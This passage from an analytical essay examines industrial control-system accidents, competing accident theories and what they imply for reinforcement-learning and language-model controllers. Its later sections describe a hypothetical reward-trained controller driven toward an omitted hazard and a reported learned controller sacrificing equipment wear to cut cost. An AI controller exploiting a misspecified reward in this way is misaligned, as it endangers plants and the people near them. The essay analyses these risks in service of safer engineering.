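More than half of the accidents in the French processing study happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. For sensors, the ministry compared the accidents with all the others in the same industry, using this measure:

influence factor = share among sensor accidents ÷ (share among sensor accidents + share among all accidents)

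A factor of 0.5 means that a circumstance is equally common among sensor accidents and accidents in general. The factor for shutdowns and restarts was above 0.75 in all four industries, so these circumstances were more than three times as common among sensor accidents. The ministry attributes this to companies choosing and adjusting sensors for normal running. The Texas City and Bayer accidents both happened during a restart.

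This comparison is more informative than a simple percentage, but it does not give the risk per hour, because the studies do not record how long plants spend in each phase. If half of the accidents happen outside normal operation and a plant spends 10% of its time there, each of those hours is nine times as dangerous as a normal one. If it spends 25% of its time there, each is three times as dangerous. The exact ratio is unknown, but abnormal operation would be at least as safe as normal operation only if it took up about half of a plant's time or more.

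### What the collections leave out

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether control systems are becoming safer. In the four industries of the sensor study, the average number of sensor accidents a year doubled from 1992–1999 to 2000–2008. Accidents involving the processing function tripled from 1992–2001 to 2002–2012. The ministry suggests that the spread of centralised automatic control might explain the second increase. If the number of automated plants also tripled, the average risk per plant did not change.

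Limited evidence suggests that the number of sensors did not grow fast enough to explain a doubling. A 2001 survey of 119 automated French sites found that the number was growing by an average of 1.5% a year, which would amount to only about 13% over the eight and a half years between the midpoints of the two periods. Even at 6% a year, an estimate of growth in the sensor market in 2008, the increase would be about 64%. Sensors may have become less reliable or been used for more dangerous tasks, but officials may also have recorded accidents more thoroughly as the database, which dates from 1992, became established.

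Accidents involving actuators rose after 2005 and fell after 2012. BARPI attributes the fall to more reliable equipment, but it does not say how many actuators were in use, so changes in reporting could have produced the same pattern.

The collections also cover some industries and sites better than others. ARIA leaves out nuclear accidents and ordinary workplace injuries, and officials watch the most hazardous sites more closely, so a small leak there is more likely to enter the database. Chemical plants account for 54% of the processing failures, which partly reflects the number of chemical plants in France and how well the database covers them. Near misses are even harder to count. Jones noted that companies often did not report them to HSE, and asked the industry to publish them itself.

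The collections are also old. HSE's incidents all date from 1995 or earlier, and the French studies end between 2011 and 2018. In 2003 HSE said that its findings still applied despite great changes in technology, and in 2020 BARPI said the same of the first two French studies, citing recent accidents. This is plausible for mistakes such as an unreviewed change or a missing alarm, which don't depend on a particular kind of computer. The percentages are less likely to still hold, and none of the classifications covers controllers that learned their behaviour from data.

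## What the accidents share, and what investigators concluded about automation

In each of these twelve accidents, a signal was false, missing or disbelieved. The last column gives the approximate time people had to notice the problem before the main damage occurred.

| Accident | The signal | Who or what acted on it | Other evidence at the time | State of the protection | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
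| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Valve light out while the valve was open; misleadingly high water level | Operators cut back the emergency cooling | Hot discharge pipe; pressure down to the boiling point | Started automatically, then overridden | About 1¾ hours before the core began to heat up |
| Texas City, 2005 | Level reading that fell as the tower filled | Operator kept the outlet shut | Flow meters | No trip; separate alarm jammed | Over 3 hours to the overflow |
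| Buncefield, 2005 | Stuck level gauge | Supervisors relied on its alarms | A level that stayed still during a delivery | High-level switch disabled by its test lever | 2½ hours to the overflow |
| Bayer, 2008 | Rising temperature that looked like a normal start-up | Operators carried on with the start-up | Laboratory samples | Both interlocks bypassed | Nearly 4 hours to the explosion |
| Caribbean Petroleum, 2009 | No level on the screen; doubtful dial reading | Supervisor calculated the filling time from the dial | None as it happened | None | Under an hour after the last calculation |
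| Marshall, 2010 | Correct leak alarms, taken for false ones | Control-room staff restarted the line twice | Zero pressure, and later missing oil | 10-minute limit, which staff exceeded | 10 hours before the first restart |
| Main Pass, 2023 | Pressure data that the controller doubted | Controller did not shut the line down | None known beyond the same data | No leak alarm | Over 11 hours, while oil escaped |
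| Taum Sauk, 2005 | Level reading 4 feet too low | Controller kept a pump running | Powerhouse gauge; rate of filling | Backup probes hung too high | About a day after the gauge showed the error |
| San Bruno, 2010 | Pressure signal lost in a power fault | Control system opened the valves fully | Control room noticed within 4 minutes | Backup valve worked, but the pipe was defective | 50 minutes to the rupture |
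| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Pressure in an abandoned main | Regulators opened fully | Correct readings in Columbus, Ohio | Backup regulator sensed the same main | 14 minutes to the first emergency call |
| Bellingham, 1999 | Screens that stopped updating | Controller's command to start a pump failed | Phone contact with other stations | Unreliable relief valve | 9 minutes to the rupture |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Some gas alarms silenced | Bridge crew left the engines running | Other gas alarms on the bridge | One automatic shutdown disabled | Probably very little |

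### Misled people and misled controllers

In the first seven accidents, people had a false or ambiguous picture of the process and made the damaging decisions themselves. Bayer fits only partly, because an operator had let the waste into a cold vessel before any reading misled the crew. At Taum Sauk, in San Bruno and in the Merrimack Valley, automatic equipment drove the process towards failure while working as designed.

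Bellingham and Deepwater Horizon belong in neither group. The pipeline controller at Bellingham knew what he wanted to do, but his computer did not respond. The officer on the rig's bridge received correct gas alarms but had no instructions for using them to decide when to stop the engines.

A better screen might have helped the operator at Texas City, but it would have done little in the Merrimack Valley. The controller in Columbus had correct readings within minutes but no way to close a valve.

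People usually had hours to correct their mistake, but in the case of the gas regulators they had less than one. The extra time helped less than expected because the same people kept finding harmless explanations for new readings. However, this comparison leaves out every case in which someone used the time to prevent an accident.

Most of the crews also had evidence that did not depend on the faulty signal. To use it, they generally had to compare two readings, such as a level with a flow or a pressure with a temperature, and nobody was assigned to do that. Caribbean Petroleum is the clearest exception, because its staff could not see changes in the ship's pumping rate.

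### Perrow: complex plants and inevitable accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the President's Commission on Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he called the improvements in training, equipment and design that followed the accident "useful, if minor, steps". He thought some plants would have accidents however hard people tried to prevent them.

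Perrow's argument rests on two properties of a plant, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex plant, parts affect one another in ways that people do not expect or cannot see. In a tightly coupled plant, one event follows another with little time or slack for anyone to step in. If a plant has both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into an accident before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design. The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on Three Mile Island: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

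Three Mile Island fits this description well. A stuck valve, closed feedwater valves and boiling water produced a combination of readings the crew had never practised handling. Buncefield and Caribbean Petroleum fit badly, because an overflowing tank is easy to understand. Marshall was not tightly coupled either, since the staff had ten hours before they restarted the line. The Merrimack Valley accident did unfold quickly, through a connection the street crew could not see, but the gas company had warned its staff about that kind of failure three years earlier.

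Perrow's argument about safeguards holds up better. He said that backup devices make a plant more complex and can themselves cause accidents. At Buncefield, the lever for testing the switch could disable it. At Taum Sauk, attempts to prevent false trips made the backup probes useless.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that backups have limits but point out that engineers can also make a plant safer by simplifying it. They criticise Perrow for rating whole industries, when complexity and coupling depend on the design of each plant. The rebuilt Merrimack Valley network supports their argument, because with a regulator at each home it does the same job as the old one but is less tightly coupled.

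They also quote Perrow admitting that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by how often it had accidents. If he did, the link between coupling and accidents is partly circular.

Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, is harsher, arguing in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly, and is wrong in some crucial respects.

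Perrow could accept the first point and keep his main conclusion. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he agreed that failed regulation and ignored warnings accompany many disasters, and that governments and businesses can always do more. He still thought some systems too dangerous to exist, because no amount of effort could make them safe. Showing that people could have prevented each of these twelve accidents does not refute him, since they might still be unable to prevent all such accidents. But if a preventable accident never counts against the theory, accident reports can do little to test it.

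### Leveson: a wrong model of the process

Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer, treats safety as a control problem. In her account, accidents result from inadequate control over the effects of broken parts, outside disturbances or interactions between parts that work properly.

Leveson and colleagues illustrate the last of these with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all met their specifications.

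One argument is that every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. A person's model is a mental picture of what is going on, while a machine's may be only an assumption built into a formula. Accidents often follow when the process changes but the model isn't updated.

| Accident | Controller | Assumption | What made it untrue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Operators | A high pressurizer level means the cooling system is full | Boiling elsewhere pushed the level up |
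| Texas City | Operator | The reading shows the height of the liquid | Liquid covered the whole sensor |
| Marshall | Control-room staff | Low pressure means a vapour bubble | The pipe had broken |
| Taum Sauk | Programmable controller | The sensors are 1,500 feet above sea level | Their fastenings failed and they moved up the slope |
| Merrimack Valley | Gas regulators | Opening the valve raises the pressure at the sensing point | A crew had cut that pipe off from the supply |

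This describes people and machines equally well, which neither Perrow nor Hopkins tries to do. It also explains how an accident can happen when no instrument is broken.

A wrong model explains the San Bruno accident less well. The control system did register the pressure incorrectly, but the pipe burst mainly because of a bad weld. A wrong model also explains little about the officer on Deepwater Horizon, who correctly believed there was gas on the rig.

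Leveson and colleagues can answer that control includes the work of managers, inspectors and regulators, so failing to find a bad weld is also a failure of control. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory so broad that it is hard to think of an accident that would contradict it. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, published by IChemE, warns that accident analysis usually relies on ready-made models, including Leveson's, and that investigators tend to find what they look for.

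The better defence of her approach is that engineers can use it before an accident, by listing a controller's assumptions and asking what would make each one untrue. But few companies do this routinely. In *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, Wood (2018) notes that such methods take considerable expertise and money, so investigators normally save them for major disasters. She adds that Leveson and others acknowledge that these models have prevented fewer serious accidents than people might have hoped.

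### Hopkins: faults that companies already knew about

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) contrasts Perrow's explanation with one based on management failures. The earlier warnings that never reached the operators support the management explanation.

Some of the failings at Texas City were also present in the blowout on Deepwater Horizon. *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents* (Wood and Allford, 2025), a guide from the European Commission's research centre, lists neglected maintenance, misleading instruments, a casual attitude to procedures and inappropriate cost-cutting among those the two accidents shared.

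Several of the accidents in the table involved faults that people at the site already knew about. Staff at Texas City, Buncefield and Taum Sauk knew that their level instruments were unreliable, and operators at Bayer had bypassed an interlock on purpose.

Some of the decisive faults were new, unknown or forgotten rather than tolerated. Nobody at Bellingham had reason to expect the computers to slow down that afternoon. Buncefield's staff put up with a bad gauge, but did not know that the backup switch could not work. In the Merrimack Valley, several people knew about the sensing lines, but the work plan left them out.

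There is also a statistical objection to Hopkins. Suppose one device in ten at an ordinary plant has an unfinished repair request. After an accident, investigators examine ten devices. Even if the requests had nothing to do with the accident, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

A known fault is therefore weak evidence that a company was unusually careless. Hopkins could reply that the fault at Texas City was in the instrument that misled the operator, not just one of many on a repair list. This is a good answer for Texas City and Taum Sauk, but it is less convincing for Deepwater Horizon, where investigators could not establish whether the disabled shutdown made any difference.

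If management is the main problem, well-run organisations should be able to avoid accidents even with dangerous technology. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied some that seemed to do so, such as US air traffic control and Navy aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations had technical expertise, paid close attention to small problems and were willing to let front-line staff make decisions.

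Leveson and colleagues doubt that a refinery could simply copy the habits of organisations with good safety records. Studying only those organisations cannot show that the habits produced the records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather with little consequence, whereas a refinery loses money whenever it delays a start-up.

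### More automation, or less?

Investigators often asked for more automation, usually along with better information or training. None of the recommendations described here would have returned a plant to manual control. After Texas City, Buncefield and Caribbean Petroleum, investigators wanted automatic protection against overfilling. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators to leave the automatic cooling on and required clearer displays. US pipeline investigators asked for leak-detection software, better screens and more practice, but left the decision to shut down with the human controller.

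Investigators mostly asked for automatic protection, even though automatic equipment caused the overpressure at San Bruno and in the Merrimack Valley. That equipment was there for ordinary control of gas pressure, not for protection. More protection would have helped only if it measured the right thing in the right place. Buncefield and Taum Sauk already had automatic shut-offs, and neither worked.

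Automatic protection that follows a simple rule to stop works only if stopping is safe and the machine has a clear sign of when to do it. Leveson and colleagues illustrate the first condition with aircraft landings. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing, because there is little other traffic and flying around again is almost always safe. A pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may fly towards another aircraft.

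| Process | Is there a clear sign of danger? | Is it safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a tank or reservoir | Yes, a high level | Usually |
| Pumping oil through a pipeline | Often not, because a pressure drop can be harmless | Usually |
| Supplying gas to homes | High pressure is clear, but a lost signal is not | Not always, because homes may lose their heating |
| Running a reaction that produces heat | It depends on the stage of the reaction | Not by freezing the controls, because the reaction continues |

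Investigators were more willing to demand automatic shut-offs for fuel tanks than for oil pipelines, perhaps because a pipeline with an automatic shut-off would stop at every false leak alarm. Its owner would then be tempted to bypass the shut-off.

Leveson and colleagues rank backup devices and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a plant safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or reduce its likelihood in other ways. A spillway at Taum Sauk and a safer location for the trailers at Texas City would have been such measures. But a fuel depot has to store fuel, so it will still need a way to stop a tank overflowing.

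In a study of control rooms and control computers, the French Ministry of Ecology estimated that missing automation caused or worsened 16% of accidents, or 50 of 325 cases. In the chemical industry the figure was 21%. The missing functions were divided almost equally between running the process and keeping it safe.

One of these cases is a strong argument for automation. In March 2008, a refinery pipe leaked 478 tonnes of fuel oil over five hours while workers were loading a ship in the Loire estuary. Someone on a barge noticed the oil. The refinery then had to install leak detection with an alarm in the control room, and a device to monitor how much fuel left the tank and entered the loading line.

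Another case shows how uncertain the 16% is. In August 1997, a false electrical signal at a French chemical plant automatically closed a vessel's outlet valve. The vessel filled with liquid ammonia, which leaked and poisoned workers. The ministry classed the accident as insufficient automation because the local controls had no alarm, but it is also evidence of a failure in the existing automation. Afterwards, the company added an alarm and a safety device independent of the process controller.

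The other 275 cases involved a failure of the control equipment or the people supervising it, and outnumber the cases of missing automation by more than five to one. An accident database leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, so this ratio does not show that automation does more harm than good. Suppose a group of tanks would overflow 100 times without trips, and that trips prevent 90 of these overflows but cause five other accidents by stopping pumps at a bad moment. The database would then contain 15 accidents involving automation and none caused by a lack of it, even though the trips had reduced the number of accidents by 85.

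The ministry concluded that automation improves safety, but wanted companies to design it around the control-room operator. Operators who once opened valves by hand now supervise equipment that does it, and may gradually lose their understanding of the process. The ministry recommended regular practice with breakdowns and unusual situations, if possible on a realistic simulator. It also wanted companies to promise never to punish anyone for a decision meant to improve safety, even if it proved unnecessary and reduced production. At Marshall, such a promise might have made it easier to keep the pipeline shut.

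### Hindsight and the choice of causes

Because investigators know the outcome, the important readings stand out far more than they did at the time, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The safety researchers Reiman and Rollenhagen add that when an accident contradicts people's ideas about safety, they often explain it in a way that fits those ideas.

The evidence in the opening table has the same weakness. At Three Mile Island, the discharge pipe temperature was one reading in a room full of alarms. A fairer test of a warning sign is how often it had appeared without an accident. At Texas City, very high readings had been common in earlier start-ups, so another one would not have seemed alarming.

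Some people gave warnings before the accidents, so those warnings cannot be dismissed as hindsight. For example, the supervisor at Buncefield requested a second high-level switch, and the employee at Taum Sauk offered to lower the backup probes.

The choice of causes also depends on who is investigating. Wood and Allford note that a company's own team may avoid criticising its leaders, a national safety board may favour more regulation, and a team influenced by a trade union may concentrate on management. They advise investigators to test their conclusions against other explanations and never to accept human error as the root cause. They also defend using people's accounts of what they believed at the time. These accounts are subjective, but investigators can't learn from a control-room log why an operator trusted a gauge.

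Their guide recommends a deeper investigation when an accident is more serious or more likely to happen again. Only the deepest investigation is certain to examine company policy and spending. Investigators will find management failures more often after disasters partly because they are more likely to look for them.

Routine reports examine causes less deeply. Wood examined 108 European reports on accidents and near misses from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 42% drew purely technical lessons and only 17% dealt with the wider organisation. She doubts that so many of the accidents had only technical causes. In France, BARPI learns the underlying causes in only 30% of cases, according to its guide *L'analyse des incidents et des accidents* (Xhaard-Bollon, 2025). Because so much information is missing, nobody can say how often companies knew about the faults behind smaller accidents.

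The French guide explains its method with a story about a driver who has a puncture at dusk and stops just beyond a bend. Another car hits his, and he blames its young driver for speeding. When a friend later questions him, he realises that he also contributed to the accident. He had ignored a mechanic's warning about worn tyres, carried no reflective vest and put his warning triangle in the wrong place.

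Under the guide, companies should reject both "human error" and bad luck as explanations, and an analysis is in principle complete only when every immediate failure has at least one underlying cause. This discourages companies from ending an investigation by blaming the nearest worker. But an investigator who has to find an underlying cause will usually find one, even when the failure was bad luck, such as a nail puncturing a new tyre.

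Investigators' recommendations also depend on considerations other than the causes they find, which Lundberg and colleagues (2010) examined in *What you find is not always what you fix*. One likely consideration is how easy a change is to make and check. A company can buy an automatic trip and an inspector can test it, whereas Wood and Allford acknowledge that effective action on attitudes and safety culture is harder to define.

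## What the accident record implies for learned controllers

The automatic equipment in these accidents followed rules that people had written, such as an instruction to stop a pump at 1,594 feet. A learned controller's behaviour comes instead from fitting a model to data, or from trial and error on a simulated plant.

None of the twelve accidents involved a learned controller. The joint guidance on AI in industrial control from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), also cites no accident attributed to one. This is weak evidence of safety, because learned controllers are still new to industrial plants. Most of what these accidents imply about learned controllers is inference, though recent experiments have tested parts of it.

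Learned controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, normally in a simulator, and receives a score called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts itself to increase the reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns sensor readings into commands such as valve positions. Most policies stop changing when training ends, but some keep learning from the live plant.

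### A distillation column in Japan

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning program from Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, ran both valves for 35 days without operators taking over. ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt it permanently the next year (Yokogawa, 2023).

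The program was still running in 2026, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which reports on a talk by the ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura. The engineers first trained the policy on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy began controlling the valves directly only after those six months.

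The policy can move the two valves within limits that engineers wrote as ordinary rules. The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems remain active, and operators can switch the policy off and return to conventional control. Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since grown comfortable with it. The AI keeps the level within about 5% of its target and has cut steam use by 40%.

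Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage, but even if the report is accurate, the record is too short to show a low rate of dangerous failures. A controller that failed dangerously once every four years on average would still have a 37% chance of running for four years without such a failure. The limits and interlocks are therefore a better reason for confidence than the clean record. Sakura did not describe what the policy does during a start-up.

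### False and missing measurements

At Taum Sauk, the controller followed its program correctly, but the water-level reading it used was false. A learned controller that relied on the same reading would probably have kept pumping too. Many learned controllers take in dozens of readings, which might help if the others contradict the false one. But each added sensor can also give false readings, and engineers may not be able to tell which sensors most affect the controller's output.

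Several experiments show that learned controllers can cope well with missing sensors. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained a policy to control the plasma in a simulated fusion machine, setting a random 30% of the magnetic sensor channels to zero in each training run. The trained policy worked with many combinations of sensors and needed no backup controller.

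*Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026) describes a learned controller that reduced the energy lost in a simulated fluid flowing past an obstacle. In tests where sensors failed at random, with a probability of up to 50% at each step, a second learned model filled in the missing values. The controller still saved almost as much energy as it did with every sensor working.

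These results are encouraging for accidents like San Bruno, where the control system lost its pressure signal. They are less relevant to Taum Sauk or Buncefield, where the sensors kept sending believable readings. A controller would have to detect that such readings were wrong before it could replace them.

*From Data to Valves* (2026), which describes a self-learning system for heating and cooling buildings, addresses part of this problem. The system's forecasting model has a proven bound on how much any single corrupt reading can affect it. But a gauge stuck for two and a half hours, as at Buncefield, would send about 30 corrupt readings at the system's five-minute intervals.

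*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) included a false reading in its simulation of a chemical plant with eight ordinary control loops and 11 interlocks. A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, took the operator's place. It could change the loops' targets and start spare pumps, but could not override the interlocks.

In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The pressure loop was set to hold a reading of 3.0 bar, so it would have pushed the true pressure towards 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which an interlock was set to cut the heat and open the vents. With no AI and the fault uncorrected, the plant stopped after a little over three hours. This was not among the seven scenarios that most of the AI agents failed to handle.

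The simulation gave the interlocks the true pressure, an advantage that real interlocks lack. In the Merrimack Valley, the backup regulator sensed pressure in the same out-of-service main as the primary regulator. A test in which the protection always has correct readings can't show what happens when one fault gives false readings to both the controller and its backup.

Some tests leave out faulty sensors. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), for example, covers 13 abnormal situations at a simulated chemical plant, none of which includes an artificial sensor fault.

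A false reading does not always do much harm, even under a fixed rule. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 building zones for 30 days, using a simple rule that increased ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million. When the sensors drifted at eight times the normal rate, 7% of the rule's decisions differed from those it would have made with the true values. Air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed.

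Small sensor errors probably change a controller's decision mainly when the true value is close to the threshold, where either decision is acceptable. Engineers therefore cannot judge a controller's safety from how often a bad sensor changes its decisions. A reservoir a foot from overflowing has much less room for error than an office with slightly stale air.

### A stuck gauge on the example tank

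If the gauge on the example fuel tank sticks at 6 metres during filling, a fixed rule that closes the valve at a reading of 8 metres never triggers, and the tank overflows four hours later.

Now suppose a learned policy receives both the gauge reading and the flow into the tank. In effect, it keeps its own estimate of the level. The flow raises this estimate by a metre an hour, while the gauge pulls it back towards 6:

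rate of change of the estimate = 1 − k × (estimate − 6)

The number k describes how strongly the policy relies on the gauge. The estimate levels off at 6 + 1/k metres. The policy closes the valve when the estimate reaches 8 metres, which happens only if k is below 0.5.

If the gauge was always right during training, a policy that relied on it heavily (a high k) would have scored well. With k at 1, the estimate never exceeds 7 metres and the tank overflows. If the training included many stuck gauges, k might be 0.25, and the policy would close the valve after 2.8 hours, with the true level at 8.8 metres.

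A material-balance check could be much faster. After 15 minutes, the metered flow implies that the level should have risen by 0.25 metres, but the gauge has not moved. A check set to stop the pump at that difference would do so regardless of which controller was running it.

| Controller | Without a material-balance check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Overflows after 4 hours | Pump stops after 15 minutes, at 6.25 metres |
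| Learned, trained only with working gauges | Overflows after 4 hours | The same |
| Learned, trained with stuck gauges too | Closes the valve after 2.8 hours, at 8.8 metres | The same |

The separate switch at 9.5 metres would also prevent both overflows, if it worked.

The check is only as accurate as the flow meter. A meter that reads 3% high would produce a difference of 0.24 metres by the end of an eight-hour filling, just under the limit, and one that reads 5% high would cause a false stop after five hours. The outflow meter at Texas City would have made such a check unreliable, because it showed liquid leaving through a closed valve.

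An engineer could find k in this formula and change it. In a neural network, reliance on the gauge is spread over thousands of numbers, so the engineer would have to find it by testing the policy with stuck gauges. Some researchers already supply the comparison directly, as in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), where the signals from a simulated reactor include the mismatch between its flows and its contents.

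### Start-ups and other unfamiliar conditions

Restarts were over-represented in the French sensor accidents, but they are rare in the data a controller might learn from. A unit that takes one day to restart each year spends less than 0.3% of its time restarting.

The records of past start-ups may also contain bad habits. At Texas City, crews usually let the liquid rise above the transmitter's range. A controller trained to imitate them would probably have learned to do the same, though nobody has trained one on those records.

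A simulator can train a controller on thousands of start-ups, more than any human operator could practise. But the simulator must reproduce the instruments' faults. If the simulated Texas City gauge always showed the true level, the controller would never encounter a reading that fell while the tower filled.

Learned controllers have struggled in real buildings when conditions differed from those in their training data. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one that researchers had retrained on only about a month of winter data after the building's behaviour changed. On 11 March, which was much warmer, the room temperature rose above its target and the controller did not provide the cooling that the researchers expected. It performed well after they retrained it on all the past data.

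*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem. A learned controller outperformed a rule-based one on the measures below in a 90-day simulation, but did worse in a three-day trial on the real equipment.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real system: rules | Real system: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kilowatt-hour | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
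| Temperature deviation in the heat supply, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

Three days is a short trial, so the small differences in cost and efficiency could be due to chance. The learned controller's temperature deviation is harder to attribute to chance, since it almost quadrupled from the simulation to the real system while the rule-based controller's stayed the same.

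Engineers can look for such weaknesses before they install a controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) stress-tests learned policies for papermaking with sensor noise, delays and drift. It also provides a conventional fallback controller that stays 15% further inside the plant's limits. This approach suits plant start-ups only if the fallback controller can handle them. At Texas City, the operators bypassed the automatic level control because they did not think it could handle a start-up.

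### A hazard missing from the objective

HSE traced 44% of the incidents it studied mainly to flawed specifications. In reinforcement learning, the reward specifies much of what the controller should do, so a hazard that the designers forget is missing from the controller's objective.

A learned controller may handle an omitted hazard worse than a fixed rule would. A fixed rule that ignores a hazard moves towards it only by accident, but training can push a policy towards the hazard if that earns a higher score. Suppose engineers had trained a controller for the Taum Sauk reservoir with a reward for stored energy. Without a penalty for bringing the water close to the top of the wall, the policy would have learned to fill the reservoir as high as the simulator allowed. If the simulator used the wall's height from before it settled, the real reservoir would have overflowed.

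That example is hypothetical, but in the energy system simulation, the learned controller did sacrifice one goal for another. It cut costs but did worse on equipment wear, because it kept switching the heat storage between charging and discharging. On a measure of wear where more hours are better, it scored 4.4 hours, compared with 15.6 for the rules. The researchers noticed because they were measuring wear, and their results would not have shown a hazard that nobody measured.

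The language models in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant had no reward for running it, but one made a similar mistake. When a drum was leaking, the model lowered the target for the drum's liquid level. This brought the target closer to the falling level, but it also made the control loop draw more liquid out. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, whereas it would have run for 46 if the model had done nothing.

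Overall, the AI agents still helped. Without them, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. In the main set of runs, three of the four language models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight.

The fourth and smallest model stopped the plant 13 times. When the same model reviewed its own proposals, the number rose to 15. When fixed rules checked the proposals for evidence, authority and procedure, it fell to seven. As with the two regulators in the Merrimack Valley, a second check adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the difference between 13 and 15 may be chance. They also paused the simulated plant while the AI decided, whereas a real plant would have kept running. The slowest combination took nearly seven minutes on average to decide. All four models were small, so these results are a poor guide to what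 the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

### Changes that make old behaviour wrong

In the Merrimack Valley, a crew made two working regulators dangerous by closing valves half a mile away. A change like that could mislead a learned controller in the same way, and might be harder to anticipate. At Taum Sauk, the program contained the sensors' assumed elevation, 1,500 feet, so a reviewer could have asked whether it was still true. A trained neural network contains many such assumptions, but they aren't listed anywhere for a reviewer to check.

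Engineers can retrain the controller after a change, but this may alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the change, so they have to repeat their earlier tests. Retraining of this kind led to the building controller's failure on the warm day in March. At Yokkaichi, the engineers installed a new version after a maintenance shutdown in 2022, and staff say they can return to the current model if a later one does not work.

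A controller that keeps learning would adapt without waiting for an engineer, but it could also learn from a broken sensor's false readings. If the tank's gauge stuck, the controller would receive data in which opening the valve never raises the level. It might still act on that false pattern after someone repaired the gauge.

Some evidence suggests that learned controllers tolerate gradual changes well. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two controllers for a simulated pumped-storage station, the same type of plant as Taum Sauk. When the assumed severity of wear was wrong by up to 30%, the learned controller's average error grew by at most about 3%, against 12% for the conventional one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a learned controller kept simulated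 buildings comfortable after the researchers made the insulation worse, but it used more energy.

In both studies, the equipment behaved somewhat differently but still worked in the same basic way. But moving a sensor or cutting off a pipe changes what a reading means, so the results on wear and insulation offer little reassurance about accidents like the one in the Merrimack Valley.

### Using learned models to find bad sensors

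Learned models may do more for safety by monitoring a plant than by controlling it. Vyas and Mercangöz fitted a statistical model to about 25 hours of simulated normal operation. The model captured how 42 signals usually varied together and flagged combinations that broke the pattern. It confirmed a false pressure reading within one minute, but took 8.5 minutes to confirm that a vent valve was slowly losing capacity.

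More flexible models can find subtler faults. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated small temperature disturbances at a chemical plant, including two types that specialists regard as undetectable. The standard statistical method, which Vyas and Mercangöz also used, missed all of them, but methods that could learn curved relationships between the signals did detect them. These were faults in the process, though, not in its sensors.

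How useful such a monitor is depends heavily on its false alarms. Vyas and Mercangöz set each of its two limits so that about 1% of normal readings would exceed it. With a reading every half minute, that is about 29 a day for each limit. They therefore required three in a row. If successive readings were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one a year for each limit:

2,880 readings a day × 365 × 0.01³ ≈ 1

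But readings half a minute apart are not independent, because a harmless disturbance can last for several minutes. The true false-alarm rate would therefore be higher, and a simulated plant cannot show by how much. In four demonstrations the monitor gave no false alarms before the fault began, but these included only an hour of normal running in total. A monitor that gave a false alarm every two hours on average would have a 61% chance of giving none in that hour.

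False alarms may be less of a problem in detecting bad sensors than in detecting pipeline leaks, because sensors fail much more often than pipelines leak. The Buncefield gauge stuck about once a week. If a monitor had caught every failure and given one false alarm a week, about half its alarms would have been real. In the earlier pipeline example, only one alarm in 550 was real at the same false-alarm rate.

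The monitor would probably treat a start-up as a fault, because the data used to fit it included reduced production and various disturbances but no start-ups. Operators would then be tempted to ignore or bypass the monitor when they needed it most.

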